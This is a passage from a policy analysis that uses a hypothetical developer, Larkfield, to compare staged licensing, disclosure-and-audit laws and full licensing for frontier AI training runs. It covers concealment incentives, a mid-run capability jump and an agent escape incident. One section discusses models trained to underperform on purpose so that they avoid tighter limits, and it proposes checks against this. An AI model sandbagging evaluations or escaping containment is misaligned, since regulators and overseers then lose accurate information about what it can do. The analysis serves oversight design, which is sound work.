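Whether Larkfield hides the incident depends partly on how the regulator treats honest reports. Suppose a report leads to a three-month hold costing $0.5 billion, while discovery of a cover-up would end the licence and wipe out a company worth $3 billion. Hiding the incident then pays if the chance of discovery is below about 17%. If a prompt report normally leads to a two-week hold costing $90 million, hiding pays only if that chance is below 3%. A short hold for honest reports may therefore deter concealment as much as a large increase in inspections.

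This deterrent weakens as a company loses value. If Larkfield were worth only $500 million, hiding the incident would pay whenever the chance of discovery was below 18%, even with the short hold. This is partly why developers that are running out of cash face closer checks.

### A model that jumps past the next milestone

On day 60 of the main run, a saved copy of the model passes a hacking milestone that everybody expected only the next generation of models to reach. Larkfield has used exactly the planned amount of compute and the new model has no customers, so the compute cap and the customer limits again have no effect.

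The capability milestone stops the run. The regulator had accepted Larkfield's containment for a weaker model, when *H* was $2 billion and there was a 7% chance that the company was unready. If the stronger model raises *H* to $20 billion, the threshold falls from 20% to 2.4%. The 7% chance is then too high, so Larkfield should stay on hold even though it has not become less careful.

AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need contingency plans for a run that produces a more capable model than expected. Larkfield's plan should specify who isolates the saved copies, which staff lose access and what new security tests are required before training resumes. The duty officers need to practise this plan beforehand, because their ordinary drill covers only stopping the run.

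The 12-day gap between tests is a weakness. Between day 48 and day 60, Larkfield added 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than it used for the whole pilot, before anyone tested the result. The extra tests proposed earlier, which are triggered when loss falls below forecast, would help only if the jump in capability came during pretraining.

The milestone also fails if the model does badly on purpose. AI Futures Project worries that companies might avoid tighter limits by training models to do this. It suggests training a copy of the model further on the relevant tasks to bring out hidden ability, and having automated auditors check the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly. Both checks would suit Larkfield's resident inspectors, who already have access to the training records.

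### Disclosure and audit without a licence

| Story | Staged licence | Disclosure and audit | Full licence before the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reviewer | Main run waits; pilot service continues | Main run starts on time | Main run waits, and the company may have no approved service |
| Hidden incident | Inspectors may find it in the original logs | Discovery depends mainly on employees, victims or an evaluator | Discovery depends on inspections after approval |
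| Jump in ability | Run stops at the next test | Run may continue unless the government learns of it and intervenes | Run may continue until the regulator suspends the licence |

Under a disclosure law, Larkfield would avoid the $0.5 billion delay in the first story. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) supports a similar approach, in which the government avoids overregulating in the short term and builds its capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This approach handles uncertainty well if the need becomes clear before the harm occurs. But in the third story, the first warning comes in the middle of a training run, when there is no time to pass a law.

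The FRONTIER Act would require very little of Larkfield. Representative Scott Franklin said in a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and not on start-ups. Larkfield is both a start-up and a frontier developer. Without revenue, it stays in the bill's bottom tier, and a full year of its limited service would bring in about $52 million, just enough to reach the next tier.

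Larkfield would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model, but the required risk section covers only assessments made under a safety framework. Larkfield would not be required to have a framework, so that section could be empty.

In the second story, Larkfield would have to report the escape within 72 hours. If the agents had been running on the pilot model, Larkfield would owe no report, because the pilot is below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Failing to report could cost $1 million a day, or $90 million over three months. This is a much weaker threat than losing a licence, but Larkfield also has less reason to hide the incident, because a report does not automatically stop its work.

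The jump in ability would not by itself require any report before release, so the Secretary of Commerce might not know enough to issue an emergency order.

A stronger disclosure law would do better. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Larkfield would meet the spending threshold if it rented its chips all year. If it rented them only for the two runs, it would spend about $560 million and would not be covered.

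Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any model in internal use that was substantially riskier than those on sale. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish a review. The evaluator would therefore have some chance of finding Larkfield's hidden incident. Audits alone would offer less chance of this. Khan points out that the yearly audit in OpenAI's plan would test whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its reports were complete.

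Anthropic also sets out ways for an agency to block further releases or restrict models already in use, with court review and other safeguards against misuse of the power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a similar blocking power and a duty of care for AI companies. Such powers would help if Larkfield tried to sell its unexpectedly strong model. But a power limited to release would not stop training on day 60, and a report every six months could come long after the run had finished.

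These proposals all go further than the White House's 29 September accord with technology companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving the companies to police themselves.

### A full licence before the first large run

The other alternative would make Larkfield qualify fully before its main run. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) supports AI approval rules modelled on those for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, which would require developers to make a safety case before development begins. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill that would go further, the Ban Superintelligence Act. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work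 on "advanced" AI. The department's secretary would define that term and have complete access to developers' computers and buildings. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

Larkfield's 20% chance of being unready would be far above the 2.4% maximum allowed for a full licence. To lower that figure, it would need to pass tests like those in the pilot stage. If the law also banned the pilot, Larkfield might never be able to prove it was ready, even if it was. If the law allowed smaller runs without a licence, Larkfield could train its pilot, but no inspector would see how it handled the model.

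A late decision would also hurt Larkfield more, because it might have no approved product to sell while waiting. But an unready Larkfield would probably never reach the second or third story. This is the main advantage of requiring full proof first, and it grows with *H*.

Once Larkfield had its full licence, the protection would depend on the powers the regulator still had. With the complete access in the Ban Superintelligence Act, inspectors could expose the deleted logs if they had kept copies. But a safety case written before development could not include the results of day 60, so the regulator would need later hold points or the power to suspend the run. Later hold points would make the full licence more like the staged one, but with much stricter requirements at the start.

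That higher bar is right when limits cannot reduce the harm much. If a thief could cause $20 billion of damage with Larkfield's weights before the model had any customers, the customer limits would leave *H* at $20 billion and the threshold at 2.4%. The regulator should then refuse the main run until Larkfield has shown, with smaller models, that it can keep the weights safe.
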